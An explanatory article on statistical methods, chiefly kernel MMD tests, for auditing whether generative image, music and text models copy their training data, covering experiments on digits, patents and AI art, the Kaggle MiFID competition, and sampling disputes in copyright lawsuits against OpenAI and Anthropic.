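With slightly altered copies included, MMDAgg rejected in 5 of 360 runs (1.4%), less often than the rate of about 5% expected without any copying. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski caution that the usual false-alarm guarantee does not apply here, because the injected copies make the two samples depend on each other.

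The derivation fits these results fairly well. Going from 5% to 10% copies should make the fall 1.95 times as large, and with the narrow kernel it became 1.9 to 2.1 times as large. The narrow kernel is more sensitive to copies because it gives ordinary pairs of works almost no similarity, so an exact match stands out.

Two obstacles make it hard for an auditor to detect copying by looking for unusually low values. First, the originals have to be in her reference sample. If the sample is a random part of a corpus of M works, the fall shrinks to (2ε − ε²)(1 − κ)/M. The folk-tune corpus in these experiments has 23,636 tunes, so a model that copied evenly from all of it would cause a fall only one thirtieth as large as in the injection experiment. Second, a real model differs from its reference in many ways besides copying. With the notated-music encoder and the median bandwidth, a real model's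 output raised the score by 49 standard deviations, while 10% copies lowered it by 0.7. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski describe the narrow kernel's response as a sensitivity to duplication, not as a test for copying, which needs its own reference set and calibration.

### Models compared with their own training corpora

Unlike Mukherjee and Chang, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski had the real training corpus for several models, including FolkRNN and a small GPT-2-style transformer, which both generate folk tunes in musical notation. They compared 780 outputs from each of these two models with 780 tunes from its training corpus. The tests with median-bandwidth, cubic and narrow kernels, as well as MMDAgg, rejected in all 20 runs for both models.

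The same result held for text2midi, which generates music from captions, compared with its training set, and for an image generator compared with the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The experiments covered ten pairs of sources, some with two encoders. Every test detected every difference, except that the test with the narrow kernel missed one.

Two of the ten pairs show that a test can reject without any difference in memorisation. In both pairs, the same folk-tune model generated the two samples, and only the temperature differed. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely continuation. All four tests distinguished outputs at temperature 1.0 from those at 0.85 and from those at 0.7 in every run. The weights were the same, so the model had memorised the same works at every temperature.

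The narrow kernel missed only the difference between piano pieces and a model's continuations. The two sides shared their first 512 of 2,048 tokens, or a quarter of each sequence. The other three tests still rejected in all 20 runs. An auditor who concluded from those rejections that the outputs were new would have overlooked the shared quarter.

How much a rejection should change an auditor's opinion about copying depends on how often the test rejects models that copy and how often it rejects models that don't. Suppose it rejects 95% of heavy copiers and 99% of other models. A rejection then lowers the odds of heavy copying by about 4%. A non-rejection would multiply those odds by five, but an auditor with a decent sample would almost never see one. The real rates are unknown because nobody has run the test on a large collection of models with known copy rates. The test rejected almost every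 time across ten pairs, which suggests that both rates are close to 100% for ordinary generators.

### The dog competition and MiFID

A competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, provided an early large-scale demonstration that programs that copy their training data can do very well on a distributional score. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes how participants received 20,579 photographs of dogs and submitted programs that each had to generate 10,000 new ones. The contest drew more than 11,000 entries from 924 teams.

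The organisers wanted to rank entries by FID, but they expected contestants to cheat by copying, because FID gives a model that repeats its training pictures an excellent score. They therefore multiplied FID by a penalty and called the result the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance, or MiFID:

1. For each generated picture, find the most similar training picture and take 1 minus their cosine similarity.
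2. Average these distances over all the generated pictures to get s.
3. If s is below a threshold τ, divide FID by s (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero). Otherwise leave FID alone.

For example, let τ be 0.2. A model with an FID of 20 and an average distance of 0.3 keeps its score of 20. A model that copies, with an FID of 5 and an average distance of 0.05, gets a score of 100 and falls below the first model, since lower scores are better.

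The organisers read the code of the 1,000 best entries and found, as they had feared, that those with the lowest FIDs had memorised training pictures. Some contestants submitted training pictures that they had cropped or added noise to. Others built what they called a memorisation GAN, which had the parts of an ordinary GAN but learned to map each of a fixed set of input codes to one training picture. The organisers banned it after contestants had argued for a long time about whether to allow it.

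FID and the MMD both compare samples as groups, which is the property that matters here, though they are different measures and the competition dates from a time of much weaker generators. To make their copying score work, Bai and colleagues set the threshold after the entries were in, using entries they had already labelled as cheats, and chose the image encoder that best separated cheats from honest entries. They also read code to catch cheats that the threshold had missed, and let contestants appeal against penalties. An auditor with one commercial model has no labelled cheats for setting a threshold, and usually no code to read.

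Even among the 500 best honest entries, FID and the average distance to the nearest training picture had a correlation above 0.95, so entries with better scores tended to produce pictures closer to the training set. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign of widespread unintentional memorisation, though they admitted that any good model should produce pictures close to real ones. In 2022 they looked into this again with pictures of horses from a GAN. Pictures closer to their nearest training picture generally looked better, but among the closest fifth, distance made no visible difference to quality. They argue that being even closer at that range points to memorisation.

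### Copies that a classifier can tell from their originals

Some contestants ran the training pictures through an autoencoder, the type of network Stable Diffusion uses to compress and rebuild pictures. The output is nearly identical to the original. Every picture from Stable Diffusion or another latent diffusion model also passes through a decoder, the half of an autoencoder that rebuilds pictures. Even if such a model reproduced a training photograph perfectly in compressed form, the output would still carry traces of the decoder.

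Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* that a classifier can learn to recognise these traces. They ran 179,257 real images through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model and trained a classifier to separate the originals from the rebuilt copies. The copies had the same subjects, sizes and colours as the originals, so little except the decoder's traces distinguished them. The classifier detected the output of later image generators as well as the best existing detectors, and often better. The method also worked with abstract computer graphics in place of photographs, which is further evidence that the classifier relied on the traces and not on what the pictures showed.

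*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, November 2026) examined where in an image encoder these traces appear. Small classifiers trained on real photographs and their rebuilt copies identified 98% of the copies from the encoder's intermediate layers, but 50% from its final layer. Classifiers trained in the usual way, on generated pictures, flagged 15 to 25% of the copies. The traces are also specific to one decoder. A score that needed no training detected 94 to 100% of those pictures at a 5% false alarm rate when it used the exact decoder of the model that made them, and 7 to 42% when it used nearly identical versions of that decoder.

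A rejection can therefore come from traces a model leaves in its pixels, even if everything in the pictures is copied. It is hard to say how much these traces contributed to the rejections in Mukherjee and Chang's study. That study used CLIP's final output, where Pandey's results suggest the traces are faint, and an MMD test, unlike a classifier, is not trained to detect them. Coarser damage can cause a rejection even when both samples contain the same works, as heavy noise did in Mukherjee and Chang's check on damaged paintings.

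Image dimensions can have the same effect. Every real picture in Chameleon, a collection for testing detectors, is 500 pixels wide, but only 1 of its 11,170 generated pictures is, so Pandey could separate the two groups by width alone. Rajan and colleagues found that an earlier detector relied on traces of resizing because its real training pictures were larger on average than its generated ones.

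If the model's autoencoder is public, an auditor can check whether her encoder picks up traces left by the decoder. She runs half of her reference works through the autoencoder and compares them with the other half. If the test rejects, the encoder picks up those traces, and she can't attribute a rejection in the main comparison to new content. She can reduce the problem by running the whole reference sample through the autoencoder before comparing it with the outputs. She could also resize and compress both samples in the same way, since one resize and a JPEG save lowered the performance of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points.

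### Measured copy rates

Because the MMD does not give a copy rate, an auditor has to look for copies one by one. Mukherjee and Chang did this for two older models, Latent Diffusion from 2021 and Stable Diffusion from 2022. They took 2,500 outputs from each model and used three measures of similarity to find the nearest match to each output among 2,500 human paintings. They flagged an output if it was closer to a painting than 99% of human paintings are to their own nearest neighbour in the same style. They flagged no outputs from Stable Diffusion and seven from Latent Diffusion, all of which showed different subjects from the paintings they matched.

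Mukherjee and Chang expected about 25 false alarms per model and read the lower counts as evidence against systematic memorisation. But that expectation rests on the assumption that AI pictures without copies would be as close to human paintings as human paintings are to each other, and their own MMD test rejects this. If AI pictures are further from human paintings as a group, there will be few false alarms whether or not the model copies.

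The small proxy reference is a more serious limitation. If k outputs contain no copies, the copy rate is below about 3/k with 95% confidence, so 2,500 outputs without a copy give a limit of 0.12%, but only for copies of the 2,500 paintings on file. Suppose the training corpus held 100 million pictures, including all 2,500 paintings, and every output was a copy of a picture from the corpus, with each picture equally likely to be copied. The expected number of outputs with an original on file would be 2,500 × 2,500 / 100,000,000, or 0.06, so the audit would most likely find no copies. Prompts that ask for paintings in a known style would improve the odds of finding one, but nobody can say by how much without the corpus.

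The same correction applies when an auditor has the corpus but searches only part of it. Majhi and Bagchi found no copies in 500 samples, which would mean a copy rate below 0.6% if they had searched all 50,000 of that generator's training photographs. They searched only 2,000. If the model copied evenly, only one copy in 25 would have its original among those, so the limit is about 15%.

Measured rates vary widely with the model, the corpus and the prompts. The high rates mentioned earlier, for Majhi and Bagchi's generator trained on 200 photographs and for Pythia-2.8B, come from small models, and Mukherjee and Chang's audit covered old models. None of these rates can be assumed to hold for the commercial systems in use at the end of 2026.

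### Showing that two samples are equivalent

Mukherjee and Chang would allow broader remedies against a model whose output nobody can distinguish from its training corpus. A plaintiff using an ordinary two-sample test could produce that finding by collecting only four works from each, because such a small sample would probably not reveal a difference even if one existed.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, address this problem by swapping the hypotheses. Their null hypothesis is that the MMD between the two distributions is at least θ, a margin the user must specify. Rejecting it is evidence that the distributions differ by less than θ. Someone who collects too little data now fails to show equivalence, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims it.

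Their more reliable version uses the triangle inequality, by which the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. The true MMD between the sources can't exceed the sum of three distances: from the first source to its sample, from that sample to the other sample, and from the other sample to its source. The auditor can compute the middle distance. She estimates the other two with a bootstrap, which means reweighting her own samples at random many times and recording how far they move. The test then has three steps:

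1. Compute the MMD between the samples, using the version of the formula that includes self-pairs, so that the result is never negative.
2. From the bootstrap, find the value η that the sum of the two sampling distances stays below 95% of the time.
3. Declare the sources equivalent if the MMD plus η is less than θ.

A simpler version of the equivalence test treats the estimated squared MMD as normally distributed. Liu and Gandy found that it declares equivalence too often when the margin is small, because the estimate is far from normal when the true MMD is close to zero. They tested both versions on handwritten digits, comparing a set of 1s with sets of 1s that included a growing share of 3s. When the difference exceeded the margin, the normal version still declared equivalence too often, while the bootstrap version kept this error under control.

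Choosing θ is the hard part. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin at which the test would have a chosen power, say 80%, if the two distributions were identical. This suits a researcher who wants to know what her data can support, but it would be risky in court because smaller samples give wider margins. With κ = 0.6 and 100 works a side, each sample typically lies about √(0.4/100) = 0.063 from its source, and the margin is roughly four times that, or 0.25. Mukherjee and Chang's squared MMD of 0.027 between Impressionism and Realism corresponds to an MMD of 0.16, so two different schools of painting would count as equivalent at this margin. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take at least 640 works a side.

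In drug trials, regulators sometimes fix the margin in advance. A court could also do this, basing the margin on a familiar comparison, such as the distance between the works of two human painters of the same school.

Hardly any model matches its corpus perfectly, so the test will reject given a large enough sample, even if the difference is trivial. A model owner who wants to claim a meaningful difference should use a robust test, whose null hypothesis is that the MMD is at most a chosen margin θ. Rejecting that hypothesis shows a difference larger than θ.

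A plaintiff cannot show copying with an equivalence test, whatever the value of θ, because a model that makes new works with the same distribution as its corpus would also pass.

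## The experiments on digits, patents and AI art

Mukherjee and Chang tried their test on handwritten digits and patent abstracts before applying it to AI art. A 3 clearly differs from a 5, and a chemistry patent from an electrical one, so the first two studies check the method against known answers.

### Digits and patents

The 10,000 test images of MNIST include about 1,000 of each digit. Mukherjee and Chang embedded them with their digit network, which recognises 99.1% of them, and used UMAP to reduce each vector to 64 numbers. They then compared up to 500 images of one digit with up to 500 of another. The test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution for all 45 pairs of digits, with squared MMDs from 0.81 to 1.22. As a control, they split the images of each digit in half and compared the halves. The test did not reject the hypothesis in any of these ten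 comparisons.

The patent experiment used abstracts from three technical fields in a public collection: human necessities (which covers agriculture, food and personal goods), chemistry and electricity. Header lines that named the field were deleted first, because the embeddings could otherwise have reflected the label instead of the content. With 500 abstracts in each sample, the squared MMD was 0.72 between chemistry and electricity, 0.45 between human necessities and electricity, and 0.37 between human necessities and chemistry. All three differences were significant, and the test again found no difference between two halves of the same field.

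These studies show that the test can separate subjects, but neither includes a generative model, so they can't show how the test responds to copying. Running the test on a model with a known copy rate would have shown this. Majhi and Bagchi's small image generator would be suitable because its copy rate depends strongly on the number of training photographs.

### Ten styles of painting

The art study uses pictures from AI-ArtBench, a collection of 60,000 human artworks and 125,015 generated images. Rammuni Silva, Lotfi and colleagues assembled it for *ArtBrain* (2024) to train a detector of AI art. Mukherjee and Chang sampled 7,500 pictures, with 250 in each of ten styles from each of three sources: human artists, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. They compared the sources within each style so that a different mix of styles could not cause the gap between them.

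The test rejected the null hypothesis in all ten styles for both models. For Stable Diffusion, the squared MMD from human art ranged from 0.788 in Art Nouveau to 0.876 in Expressionism and averaged 0.837. For Latent Diffusion, it averaged 0.775. None of the 30 controls, which compared two halves of the same source and style, led to a rejection. Including the digit and patent experiments, there were 43 controls and no false alarms. This would happen about 65% of the time with a test whose false alarm rate is 1%, and about 11% of the time with one whose rate is 5%.

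To give these values a scale, Mukherjee and Chang measured the distances between human styles:

| Comparison | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| Impressionism and Realism | 0.027 |
| Baroque and Surrealism | 0.744 |
| Latent Diffusion and human art, average within a style | 0.775 |
| Stable Diffusion and human art, average within a style | 0.837 |
| Art Nouveau and ukiyo-e | 0.859 |

The AI pictures fall near the top of this scale, though UMAP may have inflated the high values. The scale also lacks a comparison between two sets of human paintings in the same style, photographed by different museums. That would show how large a gap the image files alone can produce.

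Using CLIP vectors without UMAP and with all styles mixed, *Charting the Parrot's Song* measured a squared distance from human art of 0.113 for Stable Diffusion and 0.081 for Latent Diffusion. The squared distance between the two models was 0.144. If both had moved away from human art in the same direction, it would be only about 0.003. If their departures had nothing in common, it would be the sum of the first two distances, about 0.19. The measured value is closer to the sum, so much of each model's gap from human art seems to be peculiar to that model, or to how someone ran it, rather than a general property of AI art. This calculation is rough because the bandwidth changes from one comparison to the next.

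The same version reports p-values below 0.0001 for these comparisons, from 2,500 shuffles. These values are too low because the formula left out the "+1". Mukherjee and Chang corrected the error in the 2026 paper, and it does not affect the conclusion.

### How well people tell the pictures apart

Mukherjee and Chang compare these rejections with a human accuracy of 58%. That figure comes from Rammuni Silva and colleagues, who asked 50 people to guess the origin of 25 human artworks and 25 pictures by Stable Diffusion. Their abstract gives 58%, but their results table gives 53.8%. The 58% matches the unweighted average of the table's nine subgroups, which counts a single expert who scored 80% as much as 16 beginners who scored 51.4%. The 53.8% is therefore probably the better estimate, and it makes the contrast with the test even greater. Neither figure applies to Latent Diffusion, because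 its pictures were not in the quiz.

People can do much better with other pictures. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), participants saw a human-made image and an AI image side by side and picked out the AI image 75.2% of the time. Accuracy was 50% for one pair and 93.5% for another. There were only five pairs, so the average depends heavily on which pictures the researchers chose. Comparing two pictures is also easier than judging one alone.

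Part of the contrast that Mukherjee and Chang call a "perceptual paradox" comes from comparing judgements of single pictures with a test on groups. A weak signal in each picture can add up to a clear difference between groups. Suppose a person is right about 58% of single pictures, and her errors are independent. If she judges a batch of 250 pictures from one source and goes with the majority of her guesses, she will name the source correctly more than 99% of the time. At 53.8% per picture, she would still be right about 89% of the time. The MMD test is still far more sensitive, since it needed only six or seven pictures in each group for Stable Diffusion.

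### Five generations of models and Monet's water lilies

Mukherjee and Chang next added three later models to the original two to examine whether newer models come closer to human art. In a separate study, they compared 200 of Claude Monet's water lily paintings with 200 imitations by each model, all made with the prompt "an oil painting of water lilies in the style of Claude Monet". The table gives the squared MMD from human art.

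| Model | Release | Ten styles pooled | Average within a style | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion | December 2021 | 0.078 | 0.16 | 0.181 |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.375 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 0.126 | 0.24 | 0.396 |
| FLUX | August 2024 | 0.167 | 0.29 | 0.545 |
| FLUX-Krea | July 2025 | 0.169 | 0.30 | 0.501 |

All the differences from human art were significant. The pictures became more convincing while their distance from human art grew, so Mukherjee and Chang infer that the models improved by learning rather than by copying more closely.

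They attribute the higher values within styles partly to smaller samples. But their estimator is unbiased, so a smaller sample makes it noisier without raising it on average. A more likely reason is that works in one style resemble each other more, which narrows the median bandwidth, so the same gap produces a higher value.

The pooled distance grew in two jumps, with almost no change in between. The first came between Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. Rammuni Silva and colleagues generated both sets of pictures, and they changed other settings along with the model. They generated Latent Diffusion's pictures at 256 by 256 pixels, the same size as the human works, and Stable Diffusion's at 768 by 768. They also set Stable Diffusion's guidance scale to 9, and what appears to be the same setting to 5 for Latent Diffusion. A higher guidance scale makes pictures follow the prompt more closely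 and usually makes them less varied. The second jump came with FLUX, which a different company built with a new network design.

Mukherjee and Chang identify the Stable Diffusion model as version 1.4, from August 2022, but Rammuni Silva and colleagues report using version 2.1. The models' release order is the same either way, since version 2.1 also came out before Stable Diffusion XL.

Mukherjee and Chang themselves describe another change that could explain the trend. They write that the later models drift towards photorealism, often producing pictures that look more like photographs or 3D renders than paintings. The reference sample contains only artworks, so a model that produces something like a photograph when prompted for a Renaissance painting will get a high MMD. But the models were trained on web pictures of every kind, including vast numbers of photographs, so moving away from paintings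 could bring a model closer to another part of its training corpus.

The results for FLUX-Krea partly fit this explanation. Its makers tuned FLUX on selected pictures to improve its artistic style. On Monet, the squared MMD fell from 0.545 for FLUX to 0.501 for FLUX-Krea, and the 95% intervals, 0.535 to 0.559 and 0.490 to 0.516, don't overlap. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that the tuning brought the model closer to Monet's style. If so, the distance shows how well a model imitates a style, and a better imitator would look less original even if it copied no painting. In the pooled comparison, though, the tuning made no clear difference.

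### Other explanations for the gap

Several of Mukherjee and Chang's controls are effective. They compared pictures within styles, so a different mix of styles can't explain the difference, and their Monet study rules out a different mix of artists. The test still found a difference when they changed the kernel, doubled or halved the bandwidth, or varied the number of dimensions from 5 to the full 1,024, although some of these versions needed more pictures. The result also held with all three encoders. It is safe to conclude that the AI pictures in this collection differ from the human ones.

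The controls don't show what the difference consists of. It could come from the image files, since Stable Diffusion's pictures are three times as wide and high as the human ones, and shrinking them to the size CLIP accepts can leave them sharper. Size can't explain the result for Latent Diffusion, whose pictures are the same size as the human ones. But some of Latent Diffusion's pictures have the words "Renaissance Art Style" painted into them, and some show a picture frame. CLIP's embeddings can reflect writing and frames as well as a painting's subject. Rammuni Silva and colleagues told Stable Diffusion to leave out frames after seeing them in most of its trial pictures, but they didn't include this instruction for Latent Diffusion.

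Their own detector classified 49 of the 50 quiz pictures correctly, which shows how strongly such collections can separate by source. But its result for Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* changed drastically when they photographed the painting off a laptop screen with a phone, and changing the contrast also affected it. This evidence comes from one painting and a detector trained for this collection, so it doesn't prove that CLIP relies on the same traces. Mukherjee and Chang's checks with noise and watermarks can't show whether it does, because they compared damaged pictures with their own originals.

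The prompts could also explain a difference between the human and AI pictures. Mukherjee and Chang say the prompts were based on the human artworks, but according to Rammuni Silva and colleagues, every prompt followed one template that named only the style, such as "A painting in Baroque art style". The human Baroque sample covers subjects from portraits to landscapes, chosen by many painters over more than a century. The AI sample contains 250 pictures generated from the same short prompt, which probably cover fewer subjects. This difference alone can make an MMD test reject the hypothesis that the two samples share a distribution.

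The Monet study has the same problem, since it also used a single prompt for each model. A better control would be to describe each human painting and use the description as a prompt, so that both samples cover the same subjects. The auditor could then shrink all the pictures to the same size, crop out frames and discard pictures with writing in them. If the gap remained about as large, file traces and narrow prompts would be much less plausible explanations.

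### From a difference to interpolation

Mukherjee and Chang's results are compatible with their claim that the models fill in the space between their training works. The pictures look like art, they differ from the human sample as a group, and a search found no copies among them. But the MMD measures how far apart two groups are and can't show whether one fills the gaps in the other.

A simple model of interpolation predicts a different result from the one Mukherjee and Chang found. Suppose a program picks two human works at random and places a new vector halfway between theirs. The new vectors will vary less than the human ones, but on average they will have the same centre. A linear kernel, which compares only centres, would then find no difference. In Mukherjee and Chang's study, the linear kernel distinguished Stable Diffusion's pictures from human ones with six pictures from each group,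 the same number as the Gaussian kernel. The centre of the AI pictures has therefore shifted away from that of the human ones.

This doesn't refute interpolation, since a real model would interpolate in its own internal representation rather than CLIP's, and it learned from far more than these paintings. Mukherjee and Chang also describe the pictures as outliers in regions where human art is rare, which fits the shift better than interpolation does. To test for interpolation directly, someone would need to get the training works and check whether outputs combine features of several of them.

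Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that their case assumes the human artworks represent the relevant earlier art and the encoders don't introduce artefacts related to the question. They recommend comparing outputs directly with training data and with broader samples of human work. Until someone does so, the art study supports only the narrower claim that these models' pictures are not a representative sample of the human art in AI-ArtBench.

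### The search for individual copies

In the nearest-neighbour audit described earlier, Mukherjee and Chang compared each output only with human works in the same style, so each output had about 250 possible matches. They used CLIP to measure similarity of content, SSIM for the structure of light and dark, and LPIPS for perceptual similarity as measured by a trained network. The table shows how many of each model's 2,500 outputs were flagged, using a threshold that 1% of human works exceed.

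| Measure | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | Expected at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| SSIM | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| LPIPS | 0 | 6 | 25 |

The seven flagged pictures look like false alarms. Five matched a single religious scene by Correggio, apparently because of its warm colours and soft texture. One matched a portrait by Anthony van Dyck, and one matched a painting by Edwin Dickinson with similarly dense brushwork.

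The low counts are harder to interpret. Four of the six counts were zero. If each output had a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the probability of no flags among 2,500 outputs would be about one in 80 billion. The 1% rate must therefore be wrong for these pictures, as one would expect if they are further from human works as a group.

The human works could also have set the threshold too high. Within one style, 1% of the works is only two or three pictures. If the sample included two impressions of the same woodblock print, or a painting and its study, that pair could determine the threshold, and an AI picture would have to be just as close to its match to be flagged. Mukherjee and Chang don't report whether the sample included such pairs.

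An auditor can test a search like this by planting altered copies of reference works among the model's outputs. She could take 100 of the reference paintings, crop some, recolour others, and run the rest through an image model's autoencoder. If the audit flagged 95 of these copies and none of the real outputs, that would be evidence that the real outputs contain few or no such copies of the reference works. They could still contain copies of works outside the reference set.

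Mukherjee and Chang report the nearest-neighbour audit only for the AI-ArtBench pictures, which come from the two oldest models. Monet's water lilies would have been a better set to audit. Monet painted about 250 of them, so a reference sample of 200 covers most of the series, and the many reproductions online make memorisation more likely.

The paper pairs the MMD test with an audit of individual works. It also warns that parties in a lawsuit could choose prompts or outputs to get the result they want, so courts would need to enforce sampling rules during discovery. The choice of reference class and the question of how much difference is enough are left to legal argument.

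No published reply or outside replication seems to have appeared. The 2026 paper's code link is still a placeholder, but *Charting the Parrot's Song* includes the full code for its own version. The AI-ArtBench pictures and the CLIP model are public, so other researchers could repeat the main art comparison with pictures of equal size and more varied prompts.

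## Choosing the reference sample and the outputs to test

An MMD test compares two distributions, and the auditor helps define both. She chooses which works count as the reference and which prompts and settings produce the outputs. Until she has made both choices, the claim that "the model's output differs from human work" is too vague to test.

The choice of reference sample or outputs can cause a rejection that has nothing to do with copying. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski took a corpus that was in genre order and used its first half as the reference for the second. Every test they tried rejected in all 20 runs. With random splits, the tests rejected in 2 to 5 of 50 runs, close to the 2.5 expected at the 0.05 level. As described earlier, changing the outputs by raising a folk-tune model's temperature from 0.85 to 1.0 also caused a rejection in every run.

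### Five kinds of reference

The obvious reference for a claim about regurgitation is a random sample of the training corpus. If the test rejects, the outputs are not an even draw from that corpus. But a general model's corpus holds many kinds of work. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in its dispute with news publishers, describes training on a filtered index of billions of web pages, some of which contained news. A random sample of such pages is mostly not news, so a model's news stories would differ from it even if every story were a copy. The auditor can restrict the sample to news, but then her conclusion covers only news. She also needs to draw the works at random, because the first thousand files may all come from one website or one year.

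Held-out works represent new human work from the same source as the training data. Barring duplicates, no output can be a copy of a held-out work, so copies can't make the two samples more alike, as they do when the reference contains the originals. A rejection means the outputs differ from new human work, as most generators' outputs do. If outsiders use works published after training ended, which the model can't have seen, the test may reject only because those works cover new events and names. Checking whether outputs lie closer to training works than to held-out ones requires a different test.

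Many auditors will have to use a genre corpus, such as the paintings in AI-ArtBench. A rejection then means that the model's outputs differ from this collection's version of the genre, so the result depends partly on what its compilers chose to include. Comparing two models against the same genre corpus is no safer, because which model is closer can depend on the kernel. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared two music generators, MusicGen and Stable Audio, with clips from an open music archive. All the tests distinguished both generators from the archive. But with one audio encoder, the median-bandwidth kernel put Stable Audio closer in 19 of 20 subsamples, while a narrow kernel put MusicGen closer in all 20. They say they can't tell from the data which order is right.

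A rights holder will usually want to use their own catalogue as the reference sample. For a general model, the test will then almost certainly reject, and we learn very little from the rejection. Even if we prompt only for song lyrics, the outputs will probably cover a different range of styles from one publisher's songwriters. A few copies among the lyrics would barely lower the MMD, so the test would still reject. A catalogue is more useful for investigating whether a model can replace it as a whole. We then have to prompt for that kind of work, and the rights holder needs an equivalence test.

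The reference can also be the output of another model, as in the API audits. A rejection then shows that the two models behave differently, but it is not direct evidence about human works. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's two folk-tune models differed in all 20 runs. This comparison can still help interpret a distance from a catalogue. If a model that never trained on the catalogue is just as far from it as the accused model, the distance is not evidence about what the accused model learned. The comparison misleads if one model trained on the other's outputs, because both may then produce the same copies.

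### Matching the two samples

A difference in subject matter alone can produce a rejection. Suppose the works cover two subjects, and the share of the first is a among the outputs and b in the reference. If the model treats each subject exactly as people do, the mean embeddings differ only because the shares differ, and

MMD² = (a − b)² × MMD²(first subject, second subject).

Mukherjee and Chang estimated a squared MMD of 0.72 between chemistry and electricity patents. If 70% of the outputs and 50% of the reference abstracts were about chemistry, and the rest were about electricity, the squared MMD would be 0.2² × 0.72, or 0.029. That is slightly more than they found between Impressionism and Realism. By the rule of thumb for patents, about 170 abstracts in each sample would usually be enough for the test to reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same.

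The same formula applies to any trait that the encoder picks up. A chatbot may add headings, bullet points and a friendly opening line that newspaper articles lack. Long texts differ from short ones, and the encoder may cut them off. An article from 1995 uses different names and vocabulary from one written today, and an encoder may separate French from English before anything else. Resolution and compression matter for images, as in the collection where width alone separated the real images from the generated ones. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski put human and generated music through the same audio pipeline and used ten-second clips of both.

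An auditor can match the samples by prompting the model for works of a given subject and length, or by selecting reference works that fit the outputs. The auditor can also shuffle labels only among works on the same subject. Every shuffle then keeps the original mix of subjects in each sample, so a difference in mix between the samples no longer causes false alarms. The null hypothesis becomes that the two sources have the same distribution within each subject.

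Matching goes too far when an auditor discards outputs because they don't resemble the catalogue, since the remaining outputs have been selected for similarity and can no longer be used to test for it. In practice, too little matching is the more likely fault, because Mukherjee and Chang count a rejection in the model's favour and careless matching raises the chance of one. The model's owner should therefore have to show that the samples match.

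### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the test should find no difference. The usual one splits the reference sample at random and compares the halves. This can catch programming errors, but it can't show that the reference sample is suitable, because a random split gives the permutation test the correct false alarm rate by construction, even if half of the works are by one painter.

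A stricter control mimics how the real samples were assembled. The auditor can compare articles from two newspapers, or works by two groups of artists. If the test rejects there too, a change of source alone can produce a gap, and she can check whether the model's gap is larger.

The controls should also use permutation tests. Some auditors instead divide a score by the standard deviation of the scores from random splits. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed near-duplicates, about 3% of the works, from their folk-tune corpus, that standard deviation changed by a factor of up to 58 with narrow kernels, while the power of the permutation tests hardly changed.

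### Ordinary use, neutral prompts and attempts to extract a work

A model's output distribution depends on how it is prompted. OpenAI's brief reports results for several ways of prompting, all concerning the publishers' articles. These figures come from OpenAI as the defendant, which argues that copying is rare.

| Source of the outputs | Amount | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 20 million | 24 verbatim reproductions |
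| Prompts about 710 articles picked at random | over 68,000 outputs | none |
| Adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Prompts by the publishers' experts | over 250 million | parts of under 2.6% of the works |

Ordinary conversations are the right sample for a claim about what users received. The rate in that sample is 0.00012%, or about 12,000 reproductions per ten billion conversations, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts the number of logs in the tens of billions. Because the rate is based on only 24 cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 8,000 and 18,000 per ten billion conversations.

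Neutral prompts, such as a request for a report on a named event, are easy for an outsider to repeat. But finding no copies in 68,000 outputs shows only that the copy rate is below about 0.004%, with 95% confidence, and that limit is some 37 times the rate in ordinary conversations. The outputs also come in groups of roughly a hundred per article. If copying depends mainly on the article, the effective sample size is 710, and up to 0.4% of the articles could still be copied in response to such prompts.

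Extraction prompts can show that a model has stored a work. For an exhibit to its complaint, the New York Times gave GPT-4 the openings of a set of articles and got back long verbatim continuations. These examples don't show how often readers receive copied articles, or how many attempts failed. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Prompts like these are a poor way to generate outputs for an MMD test, because an opening taken from a reference work makes the output more like the reference.

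Sampling settings also affect the output distribution. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used the Vendi score to compare the diversity of a folk-tune model's outputs with that of its training corpus. The ratio of outputs to corpus was 0.75 at temperature 0.5, 0.99 at 1.0 and 1.15 at 1.2, so the same model can look narrower or broader than its corpus. At low temperatures, the model sometimes got stuck in a loop, and some tunes were too degenerate to convert into notation. Those tunes never reached the encoder, so the ratios leave out the worst cases. A chatbot's refusals can distort the sample in the same way, so the auditor should count them.

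Auditors also have to decide whether to allow web search, since a chatbot can repeat an article it has just fetched without having memorised it. OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing training with browsing, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

### Song lyrics in Claude's records

Courts have had to decide which outputs count as a fair sample. Concord Music Group and other music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan Van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" of records from its chatbot Claude. The sample had to keep each output with its prompt and cover the periods before and after the lawsuit began.

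The parties then disagreed about its size. They used a confidence level of 95% and assumed that 0.006% of records had to do with song lyrics. For an event this rare, with prevalence p and a relative margin of error r, the usual formula is

n ≈ 1.96² / (r² × p).

| | Margin of error | Records | Expected records about lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | 25% | 1 million | 60 |
| The judge's order | 11.3% | 5 million | 300 |
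| The publishers' proposal | 5% | 24.5 million | 1,470 |

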